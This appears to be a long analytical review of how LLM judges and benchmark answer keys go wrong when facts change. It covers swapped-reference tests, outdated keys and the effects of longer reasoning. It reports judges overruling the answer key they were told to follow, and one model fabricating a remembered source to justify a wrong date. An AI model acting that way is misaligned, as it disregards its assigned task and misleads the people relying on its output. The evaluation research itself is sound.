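*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) indicates roughly how much accuracy a judge loses when it lacks relevant knowledge. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. On the same 500 pairs, a judge scored 0.852 with the relevant knowledge in its prompt and 0.645 with neither that knowledge nor a reference answer. With only a reference answer, it scored 0.919, partly because it could match correct answers to the reference. The comparison covers missing knowledge in general, not specifically facts that changed after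 a training cutoff.

### How the error reverses a ranking

Even without a general rate, a team can work out how large the error would have to be to matter. Suppose the team compares two systems on 1,000 questions, and the answers to 100 of them have changed since the judge's cutoff. System B is slightly better on the other 900, but System A is much more up to date on recent events. When either system misses a change, it gives the outdated answer.

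The judge correctly grades every answer to the 900 stable questions. On the other 100, it rejects 60% of the current answers and accepts 60% of the outdated ones. These percentages are invented for illustration.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 900 stable questions | 630 | 648 |
| Current answers to the 100 changed questions | 90 | 20 |
| Outdated answers to the 100 changed questions | 10 | 80 |
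| True score | 72.0% | 66.8% |
| Score from the judge | 67.2% | 70.4% |

System A should win by more than five points, but it loses by more than three. The judge accepts only 36 of its 90 current answers and 6 of its 10 outdated ones, for a total of 42. From System B, the judge accepts 8 current answers and 48 outdated ones, for a total of 56.

A short formula shows when the order flips. Let r be the share of current answers that the judge rejects and a the share of outdated answers that it accepts. System A starts 18 questions behind because of the stable questions. It has 70 more current answers than System B, each worth 1 − r on average, and System B has 70 more outdated answers, each worth a. System A's lead, in questions, is therefore:

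−18 + 70 × (1 − r) − 70 × a = 52 − 70 × (r + a)

The lead disappears once r + a exceeds about 0.74. A judge that gets 38% of each kind wrong therefore erases it, even though that judge is still better than a coin toss. Only the sum matters, so a lenient judge can erase the lead as well as a suspicious one. If the judge accepts every answer to the 100 questions, r is 0 and a is 1, and System B wins by 74.8% to 73.0%.

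The sum r + a equals 2 minus twice the balanced accuracy. If a judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 on the 100 changed questions, like the judge without knowledge in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, r + a would be 0.71. System A would still come out ahead, but by about two questions out of 1,000 instead of 52, which most teams would call a tie.

The example depends on one system giving more current answers than the other. If both had given 90 current answers, the judge would have deducted the same number of points from each, and their ranking would not have changed. The risk is greatest when a team compares a new model with an old one, or a system that can search with one that can't.

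Abstention doesn't put the two systems in the right order either. If the judge answers "cannot tell" on all 100 changed questions and the team leaves them out, System A scores 70.0% on the remaining 900 and System B scores 72.0%. But the team would know which 100 answers still need checking. If the judge had instead wrongly accepted or rejected those answers, the team would have a complete set of verdicts and no sign that any needed checking.

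## Judges that overrule the answer key

Putting an election winner's name in the prompt as the reference answer may not fix a judge that doesn't know who won, because the judge may follow its training instead. Researchers call a contradiction between the reference and what the model learned in training a knowledge conflict. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how thirteen judges handle this conflict by deliberately falsifying their answer keys.

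### How the test works

Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly facts about people and creative works) and SciQ (science), and 452 from the August 2025 edition of FreshQA. They kept the original reference answer for each question and made false ones to swap in.

One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the original reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces it with another answer of the same broad type from the same collection, here Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 writes a wrong answer that somebody might believe, here Jens Lehmann, who is also a goalkeeper. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge.

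GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to fit each reference. Two references and two answers make four pairings. The judge should mark an answer right only if it matches the reference in the prompt, regardless of which answer is true. If the reference is Lehmann, "Jens Lehmann won the award" is right and "Gianluigi Buffon won the award" is wrong.

Lee and colleagues measure the effect with the Reference-Polarity Accuracy Gap, or RPAG:

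RPAG = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

Each accuracy covers equal numbers of matching and non-matching answers. A judge that only compares the answer with the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that ignores the reference and grades perfectly from memory gets everything right with the original references and everything wrong with the swapped ones, so its gap is 100 points. A judge that rejects every answer when the reference looks wrong gets half of the swapped pairings right, so its gap is about 50 points.

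### GPT-4o rejects answers that match the key

GPT-4o behaved much like that last judge on SciQ. Its accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random swaps. On FreshQA it fell from 97.1% to 64.3%. Lee and colleagues also report how often it gave the correct verdict on each pairing:

| Reference | Answer | Correct verdict | SciQ, random swap | FreshQA, random swap | FreshQA, plausible swap |
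|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | right | 96.3% | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Original | Swapped | wrong | 97.6% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Swapped | Original | wrong | 85.5% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped | Swapped | right | 14.0% | 34.6% | 79.9% |

(The top two SciQ figures average 97.0%, not 98.5%. The paper's numbers don't quite agree with each other here, but the difference is small next to the drop.)

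Most of the errors are in the bottom row. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched a randomly swapped reference, even though the prompt contained the name or term it was supposed to look for. It also usually rejected the original answer, as it should have, so it wasn't simply grading from memory.

The size of the gap varied a lot between judges. This table gives it in percentage points for six of the thirteen:

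| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 24.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 26.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 3.8 | −0.1 |

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four collections, so the paper's claim that even strong judges are vulnerable needs some qualification. Size alone didn't help, though. On NQ-Open, the gap for Qwen-2.5 was 23.7 points with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion.

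SciQ produced the largest gaps for most judges. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its questions, which ask for precise, unchanging scientific facts that models learn well. The random replacement answers may also have been less sensible for SciQ. Many of its original answers are ordinary nouns such as "volcanoes", which fit none of the researchers' type labels, so requiring each replacement to match the original's type probably did little to rule out absurd ones.

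*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) reports a similar mistake by GPT-4o as a judge. In one example, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The response said yes, then repeated advice from a doctored passage, including putting motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. That was a sensible concern, but the task was to check the response against the reference. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and human graders had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

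### When the false key matches the judge's belief

A judge might fail the swap test because the task is confusing, rather than because it relies on what it learned in training. To separate the two explanations, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly and collected those where its answer differed from the original reference. They then used the judge's answer as the swapped reference, and the gap nearly vanished. The judges could evidently grade against a swapped reference when it matched their own answer.

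The result also shows something more encouraging, which the paper doesn't dwell on: judges don't overrule every key that contradicts them. In this test, the original reference contradicts the judge's belief. If judges always followed their own beliefs, they would do much better with the swapped references, and the gap would be far below zero. The gap was near zero, so they did about as well with the original references as with the swapped ones. How strongly a judge holds a belief must therefore matter.

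The researchers also swapped in people's names from the top and bottom of a ranking by Wikipedia page views. Famous names caused much larger gaps than obscure ones. A judge has plenty of information that contradicts the claim that Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man, but little that would contradict the same claim about someone who rarely appears in its training data.

### Telling the judge to follow the key

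If the judge overrules the key, the natural response is to tell it not to. Lee and colleagues tried this and three other changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The "direct" prompt warned that the reference might differ from the judge's own knowledge and told it to grade by the reference alone. Another prompt included worked examples with swapped references. A third asked for written-out reasoning before the verdict, and the last took a majority vote over several such runs. The gaps, again in points:

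| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Direct instruction | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
| Written-out reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning with majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 1.9 |

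The direct instruction helped in every case, but most of the gap remained. Judge prompts already in use contain similar wording. The one in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), for instance, tells the judge to use only the information given and not to rely on external knowledge. Adding such a line may not be enough to stop a judge from overruling the answer key.

That is surprising, because models reliably obey such instructions when they answer questions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-sentence document with a false answer and told them to use only that document. All five repeated the false answer essentially every time. In a similar test of eight models, including GPT-4o, in the same researcher's *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), every model followed the document at least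 95% of the time. Both experiments drew their questions from PopQA, where GPT-4o as a judge still had a gap of 18.5 points with the direct instruction.

The swaps and prompts differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, repeating a name from a document is easier for a model than calling a sentence "correct" when it has learned that the sentence is false. Results from question-answering models may therefore overstate how often judges follow the answer key.

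Written-out reasoning raised the random-swap gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points but cut the plausible-swap gap on FreshQA from 8.4 to 2.1. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the conflict between the reference and what the judge learned in training. When the reference is absurd, reasoning lets the judge use facts from its training to justify overruling the key.

They read 50 random-swap cases that GPT-4o had judged correctly with the standard prompt but incorrectly once it reasoned. In all 50, the judge overrode the reference. In one, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was Bing Russell. The judge noted that the reference was incorrect and that the answer repeated the error, said what the correct answer should be, and marked the answer wrong.

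The 50 cases show how the failure happens but not how often, because the researchers picked only cases where reasoning had done harm. The explanation also doesn't cover PopQA, where reasoning cut the random-swap gap from 27.1 to 15.7. Lee and colleagues suggest elsewhere that PopQA's many "who" questions still make sense after a swap. Perhaps a random swap there is closer to a plausible one.

Jeripity Venkata's results offer a possible mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false sentence 99.1% of the time when shown only that sentence, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. Written-out reasoning could have the same effect on a judge, because a judge that reasons in writing tends to state its own answer before its verdict. If so, asking a judge to solve the question first and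 then compare its solution with the reference could make it less likely to follow a reference it disagrees with.

Developers should be careful about reading too much into a model's written reasoning. Jeripity Venkata compared what models wrote when they accepted a false document with what they wrote about the same question when they rejected it. The two texts were nearly as similar as texts that reached the same conclusion (0.784 against 0.817, on a scale where unrelated texts scored 0.140). Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer both before agreeing that he might be a politician and before denying it. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer. This makes the 50 cases from Lee and colleagues somewhat easier to trust, although the finding rests on only twelve pairs of GPT-4o texts.

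### Judges trained to reason

Asking GPT-4o to reason is different from using a model trained to reason at length. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost 7.2 points on NQ-Open, compared with 28.9 for the ordinary version. GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers, lost almost nothing. The two Qwen models differ in their training as well as in how much they write, so the extra text alone may not explain the gap between them.

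The thinking versions also make a different kind of mistake. The smaller Qwen-3-4B shows this most clearly, on SciQ with random swaps:

| Judge | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped reference | Rejects the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 24.0% |

The ordinary version rejects nearly every answer, while the thinking version accepts nearly every one, including three quarters of those that contradict the reference but are true. The thinking version seems to accept answers that match either the reference or its own knowledge, though Lee and colleagues don't examine its reasoning.

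Overall accuracy barely improves, from 54.7% to 58.3%. For an outdated judge, this would mean fewer false rejections but more false acceptances. It would accept "Grégoire" because it's in the key, but also "Hidalgo" because it's in the training data. The larger thinking model shows a milder form of this tendency. On NQ-Open, it accepted 98.2% of the answers that matched a random swap, but also 16.4% of the original answers.

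### A new fact is not a false one

In practice, an outdated judge would meet true answers that are new to it, such as Emmanuel Grégoire being the mayor of Paris. These swaps are false. Joyce John II never won the goalkeeping award, so a judge that rejects that claim is correct. Even a judge trained before a new fact emerged will usually find it more plausible than a random swap.

Grégoire was Hidalgo's first deputy, so he is more like the plausible swap, Jens Lehmann, than the random one, Joyce John II. The results for plausible swaps are therefore the better guide. On FreshQA with plausible swaps, GPT-4o failed to accept 20.1% of the answers that matched the reference and wrongly accepted 0.7% of the original answers. In the earlier example with two systems and 1,000 questions, error rates like these would cut System A's lead from 52 questions to about 37. The random-swap rates, 65.4% and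 6.0%, would cut it to two.

Even the plausible figure may be too pessimistic, because the study contains a more direct test that Lee and colleagues don't present as one. Their FreshQA answers date from August 2025 and GPT-4o's knowledge ends in October 2023, so some of the original references must have been new to it. When GPT-4o answered the 452 questions itself, it disagreed with the original reference on 200 of them. Yet as a judge it accepted 96.9% of the answers that matched those references and rejected only about 14. Even if all of those rejections fell among the 200 disagreements, GPT-4o would have rejected just 7% of the answers in that group.

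This is encouraging for anyone using an older judge with an up-to-date key, but it isn't conclusive. The 200 disagreements also include questions that GPT-4o got wrong for reasons unrelated to its cutoff, and it may not have been confident in many of those answers.

Lee and colleagues' results by question type are consistent with this. FreshQA labels its facts as never-changing, slow-changing or fast-changing, and the fast-changing ones showed the smallest gaps. The researchers suggest that models' knowledge of such facts is weaker, so they follow the reference more readily. Another possible reason is that a judge can accept Grégoire as mayor without rejecting what it learned about Hidalgo, because both can be true at different times, while a difference in dates can't reconcile Bing Russell with Shere Khan.

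Other research doesn't clearly support the pattern. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) found the opposite in models that answer questions. A passage in the prompt changed their answers most easily when the fact was stable. But another benchmark, MULAN, found that facts that change over time were easier to update. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*.

The two benchmarks define a changing fact differently. DYNAMICQA counts edits on Wikipedia, and 1,369 of its 2,495 "temporal" facts had only two edits, one more than the stable facts. Those edits could easily be typo corrections. MULAN uses relations whose value does change over time, so it is closer to the mayor of Paris example. But when Dey and colleagues ran MULAN's test on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, only the middle one updated changing facts more easily. They consider the question open. The models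 they tested were all small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and none was acting as a judge.

A model can also hold firmly to a fact that changes often. In the experiment where models first stated their own answer, Jeripity Venkata found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave way to the false document on 95.3% of the questions about obscure subjects but only 71.7% of those about well-known ones. GPT-5.5 showed nearly the same drop. Paris is a very well-known subject, and an outdated judge has seen up to twelve years of pages that call Hidalgo its mayor, so it may hold firmly to that answer.

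An outdated belief may also be harder to correct than an ordinary mistake. In a single-turn version of that experiment, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false document on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong, but on only 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference. Models tend to get a question right when their training data covers the fact well. An outdated answer was once right, so the training data may cover it just as well, and the judge could hold to it as it would to a true fact. GPT-4o readily accepted references that contradicted its mistakes on FreshQA, but it might not accept one that contradicts a name it saw thousands of times in training.

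### Newer judges

No one seems to have published a repeat of the swap test on judges released in 2026. GPT-5's small gaps suggest the problem has shrunk, but studies of how newer models answer questions have mixed results.

Sun and colleagues warn that judges' tendency to overrule the key may be getting worse. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer only from a passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its knowledge. Such passages resemble the random swaps. But in another test they cite, GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the passage was plausible but contradicted that knowledge. A model that follows a plausible passage even when told not to seems unlikely to overrule a plausible key, so this result is weak support for their warning.

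Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models multiple-choice questions that all five could answer correctly, along with a document arguing for a wrong option. The models usually chose the document's answer, but they followed the document much less often when its claims were openly counterfactual. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge most often. The overall pattern looks similar to that of Lee and colleagues' judges, which accepted plausible references much more readily than absurd ones.

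Some teams check the judge's verdicts. The graders in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) include GPT-5.6 Luna, which is newer than any judge Lee and colleagues tested. A simple program also compares each answer with the reference and its accepted aliases. If the program's result differs from the judge's, a second model, either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, makes the final decision. So if the judge rejected "Emmanuel Grégoire" as the mayor of Paris when the key contained the same name, the case would go to the second model, though that model could repeat the judge's mistake.

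A judge could also grade by the key and report separately that it disagrees. A developer would want to see that disagreement, because sometimes it's the key that is out of date. But in Luo and colleagues' study, only about a third of the models' responses mentioned the conflict, and Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer.

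## Up-to-date answers graded against outdated answer keys

A judge that follows its answer key will reject a correct answer if the key is out of date. SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark (a standard set of test questions), includes a question about the world's most populated country, and its key lists China. The answer is now India, so a model that answers "India" loses the point.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) open *When Benchmarks Age* with this example, then check how common the problem is in five popular benchmarks. They compare the answer keys with answers they found on the web on 18 and 19 July 2025, and with the answers of eight models from 2023 and 2024.

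### Three measures of an outdated key

The comparison covers only time-sensitive questions. Each has three answers: the key's answer y, the current answer y\*, and the model's answer ŷ. Jiang and colleagues define three measures:

Dataset Drift Score = share of questions where y ≠ y\*

Evaluation Misleading Rate = share where ŷ = y\* and ŷ ≠ y

Temporal Alignment Gap = (share where ŷ = y\*) − (share where ŷ = y)

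The drift score is the share of answer keys that are no longer true, and it doesn't depend on the model. The misleading rate is the share of questions where the model's answer is correct today but is marked wrong because it doesn't match the key. The gap is positive if the model's answers match current facts more often than they match the key.

The population question counts towards the drift score whatever the model answers. If the model answers "India", the question also counts towards the misleading rate, which raises the gap. If it answers "China", it wrongly gets a point, which lowers the gap.

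None of the three measures counts those undeserved points separately, but the rate of false acceptance can be calculated as the misleading rate minus the gap. The subtraction works because questions where the model matches both the key and the current answer cancel out of the gap.

### How many keys are outdated

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score, as published | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
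|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% of 11,313 | 37.05% | 9.2% to 19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% of 3,270 | 63.78% | 7.6% to 17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% of 7,830 | 24.19% | 9.5% to 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% of 817 | 36.88% | 8.1% to 23.1% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% of 2,475 | 28.26% | 10.5% to 22.5% |

Both ends of the paper's main estimate, that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive answer keys are outdated, look like mistakes. The exact figures, 24.19% and 63.78%, are identical to the scores that one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, got against current facts on the same two benchmarks. Somebody may have copied them into the wrong row.

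They also don't fit the paper's other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini's answer matched both the key and the web on 60.7% of the questions, so at most about 39% of the keys can be outdated. It matched only one of the two on 29.8%, so at least that share must be outdated. The same arithmetic for Natural Questions gives at least 35%, well above the published 24%. Inconsistent matching of answers could move these limits a little. The other three benchmarks range from 28% to 37%, so it is safer to say that about a third of the keys are outdated, possibly more for Natural Questions, than to quote the published range.

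### Which models lose points

GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate on four of the five benchmarks, between 17% and 24%. Llama-3.2-3B stayed between 9% and 11%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but Llama-3.2-3B came out two months after GPT-4o-mini. A better explanation is that an old key can penalise a model for giving the current answer only if the model knows it.

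The effect on a comparison can be large. These are the results for five of the models on BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions, with the last column worked out by the subtraction above:

| Model | Matches current facts | Matches the key | Right, but marked wrong | Outdated, but marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.8% | 73.3% | 17.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.8% | 59.1% | 16.0% | 11.3% |
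| Ministral-8B | 59.6% | 54.7% | 16.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6% | 70.0% | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.2% | 66.0% | 8.2% | 20.0% |

Qwen2.5-14B scores six points higher than Llama-3.1-8B when graded against current facts, but eleven points lower when graded against the outdated answer key. The outdated key also shrinks GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama-3.1-8B from 20 points to three. This is the ranking error from the earlier invented examples, now in real data, and an outdated key can cause it even without an outdated judge.

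Across all the benchmarks and models, the gap was positive in 28 of 40 combinations. The other twelve all involved Llama models.

BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, but the scores above come from a test that left it out. With the passage, GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from +4.4 to −14.9 points, which means the old text moved its answers back towards the old key. A judge given the passage as evidence might react the same way, though nobody tested that here.

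### How far to trust the labels

Language models did most of the labelling. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5-14B to identify time-sensitive questions by checking whether each had a verifiable answer and whether that answer could change. They ran it three times on each question and took the majority result. They then searched Wikipedia for answers, then Google if that failed. GPT-4o-mini extracted answers from Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-14B handled the Google results, and an AI judge decided whether two answers stated the same fact.

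One reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper objected that people had checked too little of this, and the area chair, who summed up the reviews, repeated the objection. The researchers pointed to their human checks. In those checks, the model identified every time-sensitive question in a set of 150 and was right on 90% of the set overall. Search answers were accurate for 89.5% of 105 questions, and answer matching was 97% accurate.

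Those numbers are decent, but the errors raise the drift score, because a key that is still correct counts as outdated when the search returns a wrong answer. In the worst case, this could account for about ten percentage points of a drift score of 28% to 37%. The prompt used to decide when to stop searching also told the model to accept information "even if the data is not the most recent", which is odd for a study of outdated facts.

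The two models that extracted the answers were also among the eight under test. If they filled gaps in the search results from memory, their own scores against current facts would be too high. Ministral-8B had no part in the search and still overtakes Llama-3.1-8B when current facts replace the answer key, but only by two points on about 450 questions.

Some keys may never have been right. In their reply, the researchers cite a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The key is "yes", but the passage describes a paid version without adverts, which suggests that a free version with adverts already existed. The drift score doesn't distinguish expired keys from those that were wrong from the start.

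Another reviewer calculated the outdated share of each whole benchmark, which ranged from 0.8% for TriviaQA to 8.8% for BoolQ. (The limit calculated above would put BoolQ's share at 5.4% at most.) The researchers replied that their measures are about the time-sensitive questions, where models regularly lose points for being correct. Both points are fair, and which one matters depends on the score a team reports. Grading GPT-4o-mini against current facts would raise its total score by about three points on TruthfulQA but only 0.2 on TriviaQA.

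### Telling an outdated key from an outdated judge

Suppose a judge with an answer key rejects "Emmanuel Grégoire" as the mayor of Paris. The key might still list Hidalgo, or the judge might have overruled a correct key, as some judges do. Looking up the current mayor shows whether the key is outdated, but not whether correcting it will be enough, since a judge with outdated knowledge may overrule the corrected key too.

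A developer can find out by keeping the answer exactly as it is and grading it again with a freshly checked key, then with a more recent judge, and then with both. The expected verdicts on "Emmanuel Grégoire" are:

| What is causing the rejection | Checked key, same judge | Same key, newer judge | Checked key, newer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated key | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Outdated judge | rejects | accepts | accepts |
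| Both | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Replacing the key before the judge is best, because a newer judge whose training data covers the election may mark Grégoire correct despite the old key, which would make an outdated key look like an outdated judge. If the old judge marks the answer correct when given the checked key, the key was the cause. If the verdict stays the same even with both the checked key and the newer judge, the problem probably has nothing to do with dates.

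A newer judge also differs from the old one in ways other than its cutoff, and may be more lenient or better at reading an answer key. The developer should therefore run both judges on some questions whose answers haven't changed, and repeat each verdict a few times, since a judge's verdict can change between runs. A closed-book judge has no answer key to replace, so the developer can only swap the judge.

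*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) reports a real case of the first step. The benchmark tests models on current Australian medical rules, and a simple program marks an answer correct only if it matches the key exactly. The program contains no medical information of its own, so only the key could be out of date.

One question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive treatment after a single episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The answer key gave ten years or until age 21, based on a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline changed the ten years to five in 2020. Of the 28 models, 19 lost the point for giving the current rule, and eight earned it for giving the old one.

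Epstein corrected the key and regraded the stored answers with the same marking program. Eighteen of the 19 now count as right, so the old key must have caused those rejections. The remaining answer gave the correct period but also declined to answer.

### When the key and the judge are both outdated

An outdated judge is harder to detect when the answer key is outdated too, because the two agree. If the key lists Hidalgo as mayor of Paris and the judge's training data ends before March 2026, the judge rejects "Grégoire" and accepts "Hidalgo". A developer would normally take that agreement as a sign that the grading works. Comparing the judge with human graders doesn't reveal the error if the humans use the same key.

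Another AusClinBench question, about a vaccine recommendation that had recently changed, shows how easily this could happen. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 of them gave the previous Australian rule. Epstein's answer key was up to date, but if he had written it from the older rule, those 25 models would have been marked correct, and a judge based on any of them would probably have agreed with the key.

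When many models give the same "wrong" answer, the key may be outdated, which is a good reason to check the source but not a reason to change the key. On the rheumatic fever question, 19 models agreed on the current rule and the key was outdated, but on the vaccine question, 25 models agreed on the old rule and the key was right.

### Checking the answers again

FreshQA, the question set from the earlier judge tests, deals with this problem by updating its answers. FreshLLMs, the project behind it, promises a new version every week or on request, and asks users to report answers that have changed. Older versions stay available by date, so a team can say which key it used.

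Weekly updates are hard to keep up. Ecosyste.ms' *freshllms/freshqa*, a copy of the project page from May 2025, lists no versions between 18 December 2024 and 3 February 2025. The United States changed presidents on 20 January, so a December answer key that named the sitting president would have been wrong for two weeks, until the next version came out.

Copying a regularly updated benchmark also freezes its answer key at that version. NVIDIA's *FreshQA Evaluator*, a ready-made grading tool, uses GPT-4o as its default judge. Its setup instructions require a file named FreshQA_v112425, which appears to be the version of 24 November 2025. Anyone who runs the tool unchanged in October 2026 therefore has a key more than ten months old and a judge whose knowledge ends in October 2023. One of the listed questions asks for the current German chancellor. The answer in the key is Friedrich Merz, who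 took office in May 2025, so GPT-4o has to rely on the key, and would have to even if Merz had since left office.

Rechecking answer keys by machine is cheap. Jiang and colleagues told their reviewers that searching for current answers to the 798 time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions cost $49.53, or about six cents per question. But roughly one in ten search answers was wrong, so someone still needs to check the results before changing a key.

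AusClinBench stores a quotation from the source behind each key, and a program fetches the source again to check whether the quotation is still there. This can catch an outdated key if the publisher edits the page, but it would probably not have caught the rheumatic fever error, because a 2017 review still contains the same sentence even though a newer guideline has replaced its advice.

### Questions whose answers should not change

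The alternative is to ask only about facts that stay the same. FreshQA's "never-changing" questions include who painted The Starry Night and when the Berlin Wall fell. But the answers to its questions with false premises can become outdated. The answer key for "When did the first human land on Mars?" is that nobody has been there yet, and the key for a question about Leonardo DiCaprio's third child is that he has no children.

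A team can also filter time-sensitive questions out of an existing benchmark. The prompt that Jiang and colleagues used to flag such questions missed none in their human check, although about one in six of those it flagged were actually stable. Removing every flagged question would shrink TriviaQA by only 2% but TruthfulQA by almost 20%.

Adding a date to questions whose answers change lets a benchmark keep more of them. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses a checking prompt that attaches a reference year to each correct answer and doesn't count claims that only become true later. Likewise, the answer to "Who was the mayor of Paris on 1 January 2026?" will always be Anne Hidalgo. But a model with no information about the March election will also get that question right, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can name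 the current mayor.

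## Longer thinking on questions of fact

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers can often set how much. Raising that setting is easy to try on a judge that gets recent facts wrong, because it requires neither a new answer key nor a search tool. But on questions of fact, a little reasoning can help a model recall something it has stored, while reasoning for longer mostly just uses more compute.

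### Fourteen models, three question sets

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested longer thinking on questions of fact in fourteen models, none of which could search. "Test-time scaling" means spending more computation when a model is used rather than when it is trained.

The researchers took 800 questions from SimpleQA, such as who received an engineering award in 2010, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which resemble what people type into a search engine. They also used all 824 questions from FRAMES, which require several facts each. An example is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

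The researchers varied the length of thinking in whatever way each model allowed. OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have an effort setting. Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget in tokens, the word fragments that models process. For the open models from DeepSeek and Qwen, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, up to twelve times.

Most models had instructions to answer only if sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each answer with a reference answer. Its verdicts differed from human graders' in only 2 of 300 cases.

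More thinking did little for accuracy. At high effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points while its reasoning nearly tripled. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, and no more at high effort.

Gemini 2.5 did better with longer thinking, apparently because its smallest budget cut its reasoning short. Both versions gained more than six points on SimpleQA when the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing more at 2,048. One FRAMES question asks who would have been Britain's prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved her birth to 1958, then incorrectly answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that she would have turned ten in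 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

The share of wrong answers moved more than accuracy did. On SimpleQA, Zhao and colleagues found these changes between less and more thinking:

| Model | Change in wrong answers, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

The number of wrong answers changed mostly because the models declined more or fewer questions. When GPT-OSS-20B thought for longer, 95.0% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers when it thought for longer, but 93.1% of the wrong answers it avoided became refusals rather than correct answers.

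More reasoning can turn a refusal into an error. GPT-OSS-20B was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI researchers. At low effort, the model considered several years and wrote "I don't know". He became a fellow in 1993, but at high effort the model suggested 2005, claimed to remember that year from his CV and the association's website, and eventually gave it as the answer.

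Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for existing beliefs. They also report that GPT-OSS-20B's wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reasoning was more than eight times longer at high effort, so a guess made after the same number of words would also appear much earlier in percentage terms. The transcript is more convincing, though it is only one case.

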